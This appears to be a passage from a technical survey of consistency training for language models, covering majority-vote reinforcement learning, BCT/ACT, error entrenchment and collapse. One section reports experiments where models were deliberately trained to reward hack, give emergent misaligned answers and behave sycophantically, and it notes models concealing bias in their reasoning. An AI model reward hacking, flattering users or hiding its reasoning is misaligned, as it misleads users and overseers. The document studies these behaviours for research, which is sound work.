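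In a second experiment, the additional information seems to have come from documents. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) concerns systems that look up documents before answering. The researchers had a language model write six paraphrases of each question, retrieved documents separately for each one, and rewarded answers whose wording overlapped with the answers to the other paraphrases. On two sets of questions that call for long answers, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B without showing it any correct answers and had another language model judge the results.

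| Questions | Consistency before → after | Accuracy before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ELI5 (requests for simple explanations) | 62.8% → 72.7% | 74% → 78% |
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 53.2% → 59.3% | 61% → 59% |

Consistency rose on both sets, but accuracy rose only on ELI5. A plausible explanation is that the ELI5 paraphrases often retrieved different documents. The overlap between two paraphrases' documents averaged only 27%, so a claim that appeared in many answers probably had support from several sources. On Natural Questions the overlap was 39%, which left less independent evidence to combine. Repeating the training with the same documents for every paraphrase would test this explanation. If accuracy on ELI5 still rose by four points, the difference in documents wouldn't be the reason.

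The researchers also compared three rewards on a set of trivia questions, using a smaller Qwen model. The model got 51.5% of answers exactly correct when rewarded only for agreement, 54.0% when rewarded only for correct answers, and 60.0% when rewarded for both. With both rewards, the answer key could determine which answer was right, and the agreement reward could help the model give that answer when the question was worded differently. The result supports the recommendation by Pres and colleagues to combine consistency with an ordinary training objective, but it doesn't support replacing the answer key with consistency.

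A model's confidence might also indicate which of its contradictory answers is correct. In one variant of their search for mutually predictable labels, Wen and colleagues kept the label the model was most confident about and changed the related labels to fit. This improves accuracy if the model is more confident when it is right, but if the model is confidently wrong, it spreads the error to the related labels.

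Extra computation can also help. Gu and Chen found that turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini raised the share of questions it answered correctly in all five wordings from 60.3% to 85.4%, although its accuracy on the original wording didn't improve. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% when they turned reasoning on.

### Designing the test

A developer can test whether a consistency method improves accuracy by comparing the original model, a more consistent version, and a control version.

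During the test, the consistency method should not add knowledge from new documents, correct labels or answers from stronger models. If the real system will use such sources, the control needs access to them too. Otherwise the developer would mistake gains from these sources for gains from consistency.

The control should match the tested method in everything except the pressure to agree. For repaired forecasts, the control can be the comparison Paleka and colleagues recommend, in which the model considers the same related questions and then answers freely. For reinforcement learning, it can be a model trained on the same questions for the same number of steps, with the rewards shuffled among its answers. Some models improve under almost any reward, and this control measures that effect. When the method is supposed to transfer knowledge between languages or wordings, a better control is to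 train for agreement within each one, as in the experiment by Elhady and colleagues.

All three versions then answer the same labeled questions, which must not have appeared in training. The developer should grade every question in each related group, including the opposites and paraphrases. Grading only the original wordings would have missed the improvement in GPT-5.4-mini and might have made the negation repair look worse than it was. It also helps to run a few consistency checks that the method didn't target.

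Here is an invented result for 1,000 labeled questions:

| Version | Consistency | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80% | 70% |
| Control | 82% | 73% |
| More consistent version | 96% | 74% |

The more consistent version was 4 points more accurate than the original. The control gained 3 points without any pressure to agree, so at most 1 point is due to consistency, and even that is uncertain. Suppose there are 90 questions that only one of the two trained versions answers correctly, 50 by the more consistent version and 40 by the control. The difference is 10 questions, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{90} \approx 9.5$, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 2.9. Four times as many questions would halve this uncertainty.

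The test needs fewer labels if the method edits only conflicting yes-or-no answers. Accuracy can then change only on the conflicts, so the developer needs to label only a random sample of them. Suppose 20% of the pairs conflict, and the method picks the right answer in 130 of 200 labeled conflicts. Then $s$ is 65%, give or take 7 points, and the formula gives an accuracy gain of 3 points, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 4.3. The natural comparison is settling each conflict by coin flip, which would make the answers equally consistent with no expected gain in accuracy. This shortcut doesn't work for training, which can also change answers that already agreed.

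## Predicting which wrong answers consistency training will reinforce

Consistency training can make some errors rarer and others more common, so a developer who could predict which errors will increase could fix those first. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, David Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute propose that training removes behaviors that change under the method's variations and reinforces those that don't. To test this, they trained models to misbehave, applied consistency training, and compared the rates of misbehavior before and after.

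### Four misbehaviors and seven methods

They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four kinds of misbehavior:

- Reward hacking: satisfying a grading rule without doing the task, for example by writing a program that only handles the test cases.
- Emergent misalignment: giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on one narrow kind of bad answer, in this case risky financial advice.
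- Spurious correlation: rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy: agreeing with a user who is wrong.

The sycophancy test measures accuracy directly. Africa and Mani trained each model on about 20 greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user's answer is wrong; a user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. The model either agrees or corrects the user, so it gives a wrong answer whenever it agrees.

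Five of the seven consistency methods produce pseudo-labels, on which the model then trains:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability.
- Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways and has a separate ranking model choose one.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it matches the model's answer in another format.
- Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft.
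- Self-rewarding has the model grade its answer from 0 to 5 and puts the grade in front of it.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts. A clean prompt asks a question, and a wrapped prompt adds something that should make no difference, such as the user's opinion. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) takes the original model's answer $y$ to the clean prompt and trains the model to give it to the wrapped prompt as well, by minimizing

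$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original parameters and $\theta$ the ones in training. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compares the model's activations $h$ instead of its answers. It minimizes the average of

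$$\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0}(x_{\text{clean}}) \rVert^2$$

over the model's layers and the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share.

### Which misbehaviors became more common

The run counts in the table cover all seven methods and all model sizes. The average changes are in percentage points and cover models of up to 20 billion parameters.

| Behavior | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | Change, five labeling methods | Change, ACT | Change, BCT |
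| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 111 of 175 (63%) | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 115 of 160 (72%) | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3% | 86 of 173 (50%) | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 43 of 174 (25%) | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy usually got worse. Before consistency training, the models corrected about 22% of users' wrong answers. Self-refinement raised the agreement rate by 7.8 points on average, which would leave about 15% corrected.

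The size of this effect depends heavily on one model. Across the five labeling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the version Meta trained to follow instructions. Since the average over five models was about 4 points, the other three must have averaged close to zero. The run counts also include unchanged rates as failures to reduce sycophancy, so a model that already agreed with every wrong answer would count against the method unless its rate fell.

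The reduction in reward hacking varied by method. Diverse decoding and self-refinement each reduced it in 20 of 27 runs, but the other three labeling methods together did so in only 32 of 81. ACT and BCT reduced it in 39 of 40 runs, perhaps partly by damaging the models. Average scores on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing yields 25%, were 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the labeling methods. These averages are only a rough guide, because they don't match a breakdown by model in the same paper. A damaged model may be unable to write a program that cheats because it can no longer write one that works, and it can't correct a user's arithmetic if it can no longer calculate.

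Africa and Mani measured misbehavior and general ability but not agreement, so their results show the effects of these training procedures but not how much misbehavior changes for a given rise in consistency.

### The same methods on ordinary models

Irpan and colleagues used BCT and ACT to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a preliminary test on the small model Gemma 2 2B, they replaced the activations for a wrapped prompt with those for the clean one. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. BCT didn't lower accuracy on MMLU, and it raised accuracy slightly in two of the larger models.

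These methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, the training can make it consistently unsafe. In their experiments on harmful requests, they kept only cases where the model refused the clean request but complied with the wrapped one.

Africa and Mani explain the difference in the same way: their models were already sycophantic, so the answers to the clean prompts often contained the fault. But this doesn't fit their own example well, because the clean prompt just asks for a greatest common divisor, and the model can't agree with a user who hasn't suggested an answer. The loss of ability after BCT and ACT may explain the difference better.

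Even in ordinary models, an improvement in one behavior may not carry over to others. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models to ignore one kind of misleading argument. BCT made both models better at this. It also helped Llama 3.1 8B on five other kinds of bias, but GPT-OSS-20B did not improve on them on average, mainly because it got worse on one. After BCT, the models were also less likely to mention a bias in their reasoning when they still followed it.

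The effect of consistency training also depends on what it matches. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that BCT nearly eliminated the distressed replies that Gemma 3 27B gives after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. ACT and two related methods that match internal states made these replies more common.

### How selection can raise the error rate

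Self-confidence chooses the highest-scoring of several answers, and we can work out when this makes misbehavior more likely. Suppose a method draws $k$ independent answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misbehavior. Africa and Mani prove that if $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be misbehavior as a random one, and that this likelihood never falls as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, the chosen answer is at most as likely to be misbehavior as a random one, and this likelihood never rises as $k$ grows.

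The proof uses the fact that the highest of $k$ scores is at most $t$ only if all $k$ scores are. If a single score is at most $t$ with probability $F(t)$, the highest is at most $t$ with probability $F(t)^k$, which is no larger. Drawing more answers therefore raises the winning score, and the probability of misbehavior rises with it.

For example, suppose the high-scoring half of a model's answers misbehave 40% of the time and the low-scoring half 20%, so a random answer misbehaves 30% of the time. With four candidates, the winner comes from the low-scoring half only if all four do, which has probability $1/16$. The rate among winners is

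$$\tfrac{15}{16} \times 40\% + \tfrac{1}{16} \times 20\% = 38.75\%.$$

With two candidates it is 35%, and with eight it is 39.9%. It can never exceed 40%, the rate in the high-scoring half.

The theorem also applies to wrong answers. A developer can estimate $\eta$ the same way as accuracy at each level of agreement, by grouping labeled answers by score. If higher-scoring answers are wrong more often, selecting by score will put more errors into the training data.

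### Training without selection

In most of Africa and Mani's experiments, selection can't explain much. When they sorted answers into ten groups by score, the rate of misbehavior usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups. Choosing answers by score could therefore change the share of misbehavior in the training data by less than 10 percentage points, however many candidates the method compared. Training might magnify these small differences, so they don't rule selection out.

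On Llama 3.1 8B, self-rewarding also became less effective with more candidates to compare. It reduced reward hacking by 22% with one candidate, 12% with two, 7% with four and not at all with eight.

A control experiment removed the scoring. The model answered each prompt once by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and then trained on those answers. Reward hacking fell in 14 of 20 runs, by an average of 7.1 points, and emergent misalignment fell in 16 of 20, by 0.8 points. Self-confidence, multi-view consistency and self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by only 1.5 to 2.8 points. Diverse decoding did much better than the control, so its procedure seems to have an effect beyond that of training on greedy answers.

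Training on the model's own answers changes its behavior even when nothing rewards agreement, so a developer who sees reward hacking fall after consistency training can't conclude that consistency caused the drop. This is the causal problem again, since the intervention changes the model without acting through the score. If selection were responsible for the change, the developer would look for a flaw in the score and could try to make it less noisy, as with regressional Goodhart.

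It may seem odd that training on its own answers changes a model at all. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) show that exact samples from a model's own distribution produce no change on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0,$$

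because the probabilities always add up to 1. Real procedures depart from this ideal. Sumit and colleagues put a small Qwen model through several rounds of training on its own answers, with two passes over each answer and a sampling method that leaves out improbable tokens. The randomness of its answers fell by 60%. With one pass and exact sampling, it stayed flat, though they ran that version only once.

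Greedy decoding is a more extreme departure because it keeps only the most probable token at each step. So although the control has no scoring step, it still favors what the model is most likely to write. Africa and Mani attribute its effect to a "distributional shift", meaning that the training answers differ from the model's usual ones. This explanation doesn't identify which difference reduces the misbehavior.

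Africa and Mani attribute the rise in sycophancy to scoring and selection because sycophancy fell by an average of 0.7 points in the control, but the evidence is weak. Sycophancy fell in only 6 of the 20 control runs, and in paired comparisons only multi-view consistency increased it significantly more than the control did. Among the labeling methods, the largest average increases came from self-refinement and self-rewarding, which didn't choose among several answers in the main experiments. Diverse decoding did choose among several answers, but sycophancy fell by an average of 1.7 points. On the other hand, when they used an outside reward model to choose among answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, although the average increase was just 1.5 points.

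### Does stability explain the pattern?

Africa and Mani think sycophancy survives because agreeing with the user is a stable strategy, while reward hacking is brittle and takes many forms. To test this, they had 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models answer the same prompts and measured the KL divergence between their answers in both directions. The divergence was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacks ranged from repeating a question to guessing the test cases.

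But this compares two models, and the hypothesis is about how much one model's behavior varies. If the smaller model always cheated by hard-coding the test cases and the larger one always cheated by repeating keywords, the divergence between them would be large even though neither model's behavior varied. The reward-hacking tasks are also more varied than the questions about greatest common divisors, and that alone could produce more varied answers, whether or not the cheating is brittle. Two behaviors are also too few to establish a general rule.

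The largest models also complicate the explanation. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make the behavior stable, but they didn't measure this separately. The ten runs also came from only two models, with one random seed each.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single model's answers vary in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They asked each model 175 clear questions 20 times and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Versions of GPT-4.1 narrowly trained to misbehave were less stable, and those trained on reward hacks and insecure code were the least stable.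 The insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was.

This supports the idea that trained-in reward hacking is brittle, although the questions tested the models' general coherence and not the hacking itself. It also raises doubts about using such models to predict what will happen to ordinary errors. The two least stable models had lost 20 and 16 points on a grade-school math test, so the training had damaged their abilities as well as their behavior. A misconception learned from millions of pages may be far more stable than a fault researchers added with a thousand examples.

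Another possible explanation is that agreeing with the user is a single rule that applies to every question, while each task requires a different hack. Errors that follow a shared rule add up in training, as Wilson and colleagues found, while errors that don't mostly cancel out. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to test errors that are stable on each question but follow no common rule.

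### Measuring stability before training

Nobody has established that stability is the cause, but it is easy to measure, and for some methods its connection to reinforcement follows from simple arithmetic. Pseudo-labels chosen by majority vote contain the more common answer more often than the model's own samples do. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time and the right answer otherwise. A majority vote over five samples selects the wrong answer 84% of the time. If the model gives the wrong answer only 30% of the time, the vote selects it 16% of the time.

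The developer should start with questions that have known answers and that the model sometimes gets wrong, then apply the variations the training method will use. These are repeated samples at the same temperature for majority voting, and the clean and wrapped prompts for BCT. The invented figures below show how often three errors appear under different variations.

| Error | Repeated samples | Reworded questions | User's opinion removed |
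| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saying that people use 10% of their brains | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 90% | 85% | 5% |
| Making an arithmetic slip | 30% | 35% | 30% |

Training for agreement among repeated samples would probably reinforce the misconception and the sycophancy and reduce the slips. BCT, with the opinion removed from the clean prompt, should reduce the sycophancy but not the misconception, since the model gives the same wrong answer to both prompts. Whether an error is stable or brittle therefore depends on which variations are compared.

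When a question has many possible wrong answers, the developer also needs to know whether the model keeps giving the same one. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to a question match. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ are the particular answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

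If five of six wrong answers are the same, $C = 20/30$, or 0.67. If the six split into groups of two, two, one and one, $C$ is 0.13. The index ignores correct answers, so the developer has to read it together with the error rate. For example, if six of eight answers are right and the other two are identical, the index is 1, but the wrong answer loses the vote.

The measurement should use the same model and settings as the training. When Althoubi switched on reasoning in two Qwen3 models, the index rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems. The models made fewer errors, but the remaining ones were more alike. Using a larger model may not solve this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples and in its greedy answer. In larger models, these errors were about as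 common or slightly more common, while less stable errors were much rarer. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, so a second model can help find them.

The developer can then run the method's labeling step on these questions without training on the results. If 40% of the model's ordinary answers are wrong but 50% of the pseudo-labels are, the method is adding errors. The developer should compare the two rates separately for each kind of error, because a fall in arithmetic errors can hide a rise in sycophantic answers.

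If the labels look acceptable, a small training run can test the prediction. The run needs a control that trains on the model's own answers without selecting them, because the effect of such training is hard to predict. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training on unselected answers can hurt performance, although earlier work had used it to improve code generation. For BCT, Imran and colleagues used a control that trains on two copies of the same clean prompt.

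## Deciding how far to train against agreement

Consistency training can raise a model's accuracy at first, then destroy it if training continues for too long. This is extremal Goodhart, because agreement tracks accuracy at the levels found in ordinary models but not at those that long training reaches. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on majority votes, where the developer has to decide when to stop.

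### How a majority vote becomes a reward

Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a small batch of questions, without their answers.
2. Sample several answers to each question from the current model.
3. Take the most frequent final answer to each question as its pseudo-label.
4. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Change the parameters slightly so that high-reward answers become more probable, then start again with the changed model.

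The last part depends on how an answer's reward compares with the others. One common method subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers to the same question. Suppose five of eight samples say 12 and the other three say something else. Each "12" counts as $1 - 4/7 = 3/7$, and each of the others as $0 - 5/7 = -5/7$, so the update makes 12 more probable. If all eight samples agree, every difference is zero and the question has no further effect.

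The pseudo-labels come from the model being trained, so they change along with it. Answering 1 to every question is therefore a degenerate solution, because 1 then becomes the majority answer each time.

### From doubled accuracy to one answer for everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each step used 16 problems and 32 answers per problem. They trained separately on three sets of problems: 919 from past AIME competitions, 12,000 from the MATH collection, and 17,398 from the harder DAPO collection. They then tested the model on problems from three other competitions.

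At its best, the training roughly doubled the model's test accuracy, whichever problem set it used. With the AIME and MATH problems, it did about as well as training with the true answers. With DAPO, it reached about 75% of what training with the true answers eventually achieved.

Accuracy in the DAPO run peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell. By that point the model had seen 6,400 to 9,600 problems, or about half of the set, so repeated problems probably didn't cause the decline. Training with the true answers kept improving accuracy slowly over the same period.

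After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with a few unrelated words and the final answer 1. One problem asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The original model began sensibly, by working out that the square root can be at most 44 and must itself be a multiple of 5. The collapsed model wrote one stray word and answered 1. (The correct answer is 8.)

The reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped just as accuracy collapsed. A developer who had plotted accuracy against agreement up to the peak would have predicted another improvement. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the problems, and on DAPO with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base.

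### What repeated updates do to one question

Why training increases agreement is easiest to see with a single question. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, start from the usual objective, which is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model before the update. The best solution multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the majority answer has probability $p$, its new probability $p'$ satisfies

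$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.72, and a majority answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97 over four updates. The increase is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, because the formula doesn't include correctness.

In practice, each training step goes only part of the way to the best solution. He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1, provided that the majority answer stays the same and every step makes some progress. They tested this on four problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per step. Each majority answer kept its lead throughout, and their shares of the samples rose from 7–15% at the start to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps.

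In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained separately on each of 25 problems, for 100 rounds each. The reward was the model's confidence in its own text rather than a majority vote. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its original answer.

### Accuracy should level off, but it doesn't

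If the model settled on its initial majority answer to every question, its accuracy would end at the share of questions for which that answer is right. Suppose that on 60% of the questions the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 40%, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its accuracy starts at 48%. Successive full updates with $\beta = 1$ raise it to 55%, 58% and 59%, approaching 60%. Accuracy may briefly exceed 60% if the questions with a correct majority settle first, but it can't end up below 60%.

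Real models end up far below this plateau. A model that answers 1 to everything is wrong even on questions where its initial majority was right. He and colleagues also tried an extreme version of the training. They sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 questions once, then made 1,024 updates from those same answers. Agreement on the training questions became complete, and accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. They present this as confirming that training can reach the limit in their theory. But the theory covers only the effect of each question's own votes, so it doesn't explain why answers to other questions became wrong.

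Models can also end up above the plateau. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the majority answer among 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time. After majority-vote training on the same problems, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, the corresponding figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. Training must therefore have changed the majority answer to some problems from wrong to right.

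In both directions, training on some questions must be changing the answers to others. He et al. observed this directly when they trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where its highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. The model kept preferring wrong answers to those six, but its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right.

The number of different training problems strongly affects whether these shared changes do harm. The same researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO, using 600 steps of 32 problems each for every run. Runs with 32 or 128 different problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

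Even training on 32 problems chosen so that almost every initial majority answer was wrong didn't cause collapse. The model converged on wrong answers to those problems but still improved on two test sets. So wrong pseudo-labels alone don't produce the collapse, which fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong votes mostly cancel out across a batch.

### How questions pull each other toward one answer

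Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. Consider $N$ yes-or-no questions, and let $z_i$ be the log-odds that the model answers "yes" to question $i$. Suppose that

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ affects only question $i$ and $v$ affects all of them, like a general tendency to say "yes". The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly this tendency affects each question. With three samples per question, the average effect of majority-vote training is

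$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}\,F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of "yes" and $\eta$ is the step size. $F$ is the push from a question's own votes, toward "yes" if $p$ is above one half and toward "no" if it's below. $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all questions.

Each question supplies only one $N$th of the training, so $u_i moves slowly when there are many questions. Every question also pushes the shared tendency $v$. If half of the questions lean each way, these pushes cancel. But sampling noise can tip the balance slightly toward "yes", which makes every question a little more likely to get that answer. While questions are undecided, with $p$ between 0.21 and 0.79, this shift strengthens the overall push toward "yes", and the imbalance grows. Once most questions have settled, the imbalance shrinks again.

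The outcome depends on whether the questions settle before the shared tendency takes over. Adding questions slows down the settling and leaves the shared tendency as fast as before. In simulations, collapse became likely above roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln\!\big(0.096 / F(a)\big)},$$

where 0.096 is the largest possible value of $F$ and $a$ is the log-odds of the preferred answer at the start. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial probability of 62% for the preferred answer, the formula gives about 500 questions, and the simulations gave 536. If the initial probability is 73%, the formula gives about 4,500. If it is above 79%, this kind of collapse doesn't occur in the model at any size.

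Ding then trained a small neural network to decide which half of a six-digit sequence has the larger sum. One version had a structure that canceled any shared tendency toward one answer, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared tendency back in, it sometimes collapsed, and did so more often when the tendency was stronger. The ordinary version collapsed more often when there were more training questions or when the starting model was less confident.

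This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't give developers a safe dataset size. Ding tried to predict collapse in the small network from measurements made before training, and the predicted probability was on the correct side of 50% in only 71% of cases. Most of the errors were underestimates of the risk. In one setup where the measurements implied almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

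Forcing the answers to stay varied doesn't solve the problem either. When Ding added a reward for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced overall, the network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers followed some other shared pattern unrelated to the sums.

### Questions lock in early

The developer also needs to know how long a wrong majority can still be overturned. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ten-option exam questions that a model answers with a single letter. The model settled on one answer to each question, and small random differences in sampling early in training often determined which one.

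Suppose two answers are well ahead of the rest, and let $g$ be the logarithm of the leader's probability divided by the runner-up's. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own independent score, the runner-up wins with probability

$$\Pr\!\left(Y > \frac{g}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right),$$

where $Y$ is a standard normal variable and $\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma$ is the noise that accumulates from the votes. If the two answers start level, each wins half of the time. If the leader is ahead by one unit of noise, the runner-up still wins 16% of the time, and with a lead of two units it wins about 2% of the time.

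In a real network, the answers' scores depend on the same parameters. As training makes the trailing answers less likely, it also lowers the score of whichever leading answer shares more parameters with them. The kernel is a table of how much an update to one answer's score changes each of the others. Hwang and colleagues measured it before training and used it to simulate the vote. For three models, the simulation predicted the winning answer better than a statistical model they had fitted to the actual outcomes, by between 0.057 and 0.084 in Brier score. A version of the simulation that ignored the interaction between answers failed badly.

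The researchers continued some of the runs for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 questions where an answer had reached a probability of 95% switched to a different answer. When they trained on 64 questions together, the initial majority answer won only 68% of the time, compared with 83% for questions trained alone. The initial majority is therefore a worse predictor of the final answer when many questions share a run, which is another reason why accuracy can miss the plateau.

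A developer with few labels could use the same measurements to find questions where the top two answers are close, and label those first. For one model, the top answer was wrong and the second was right on 113 of the 500 questions. These results cover only single-letter answers without written reasoning, and training without a KL penalty.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics problems with written solutions. In the 500 test problems from MATH, the correct answer started with about 58% of the votes on problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong or answering less accurately after training. By the last third of training, the correct answer won almost no votes on these problems. Problems that got worse rarely recovered.

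Average accuracy hid this damage. Across three models and two sets of problems, the models got worse on 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before. On MATH, Llama got worse on 53.8% of the problems, yet its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it improved more on the others. Losses were much rarer for stronger models. Qwen3-4B, which solved most of the problems reliably before training, got worse on 0.8%.

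### Nearly every setting leads to the same decline

Better training settings may not be enough to avoid collapse. He et al. varied four settings while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training with the true answers. Accuracy eventually declined under nearly all settings, but the timing varied a lot.

- **Updates per batch.** The most stable choice was to update the model once and then sample new answers. When they made 64 small updates from each batch of answers, the model collapsed within 20 steps, because most updates relied on votes from an older version of it.
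- **Answers per question.** With 32 answers per question, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer it stayed stable for a full pass through the problems. More votes identify the majority answer more reliably, but they also strengthen the push toward it.
- **Temperature.** Sampling at low temperature made the pseudo-labels unstable early. A high temperature delayed the decline but lowered the peak.
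- **KL penalty.** A penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

They also compared the majority vote with four confidence rewards, which need only one answer at a time. Several of these use entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is and is zero when one outcome is certain.

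| Reward | What earns a high reward | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | Giving the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities that are far from equal | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all words | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy at each word | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the words written | Repetitive text |

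The last three failures follow from arithmetic. If every word has probability 0.99, the product is 0.90 for ten words and 0.37 for a hundred, so the probability reward favors brevity. Adding predictable words can raise an average. If a 100-word solution has an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 300 repeated words at −0.01 each raises the average to −0.13 without improving the solution.

The ranking of these rewards may not hold for other models. Self-certainty was among the most stable rewards in this comparison, but *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that it led to collapse in every setting tested.

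### The starting model matters more than the settings

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on about a thousand problems in mathematics or science. Majority votes improved only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on about a trillion additional words of mathematical text. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science for a while, but after 500 steps its answers collapsed to a single output.

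Wrong labels did less damage when they stayed fixed. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced a share of the true answers with the model's most frequent wrong answers. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Some of that robustness may be specific to Qwen, since these models can improve under rewards unrelated to correctness.

They also showed that extra training beforehand can help a model that majority-vote training fails to improve. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning, and majority-vote training then improved its accuracy. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't have this effect. The improvement was larger when they first trained the model on 52 billion words of mathematics.

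He and colleagues found similarly large differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a 1.5B version trained on another model's reasoning stayed accurate throughout. Larger models weren't protected from collapse, and Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B. A stopping point that worked for one model is therefore unreliable for another.

### Stopping on a small labeled set

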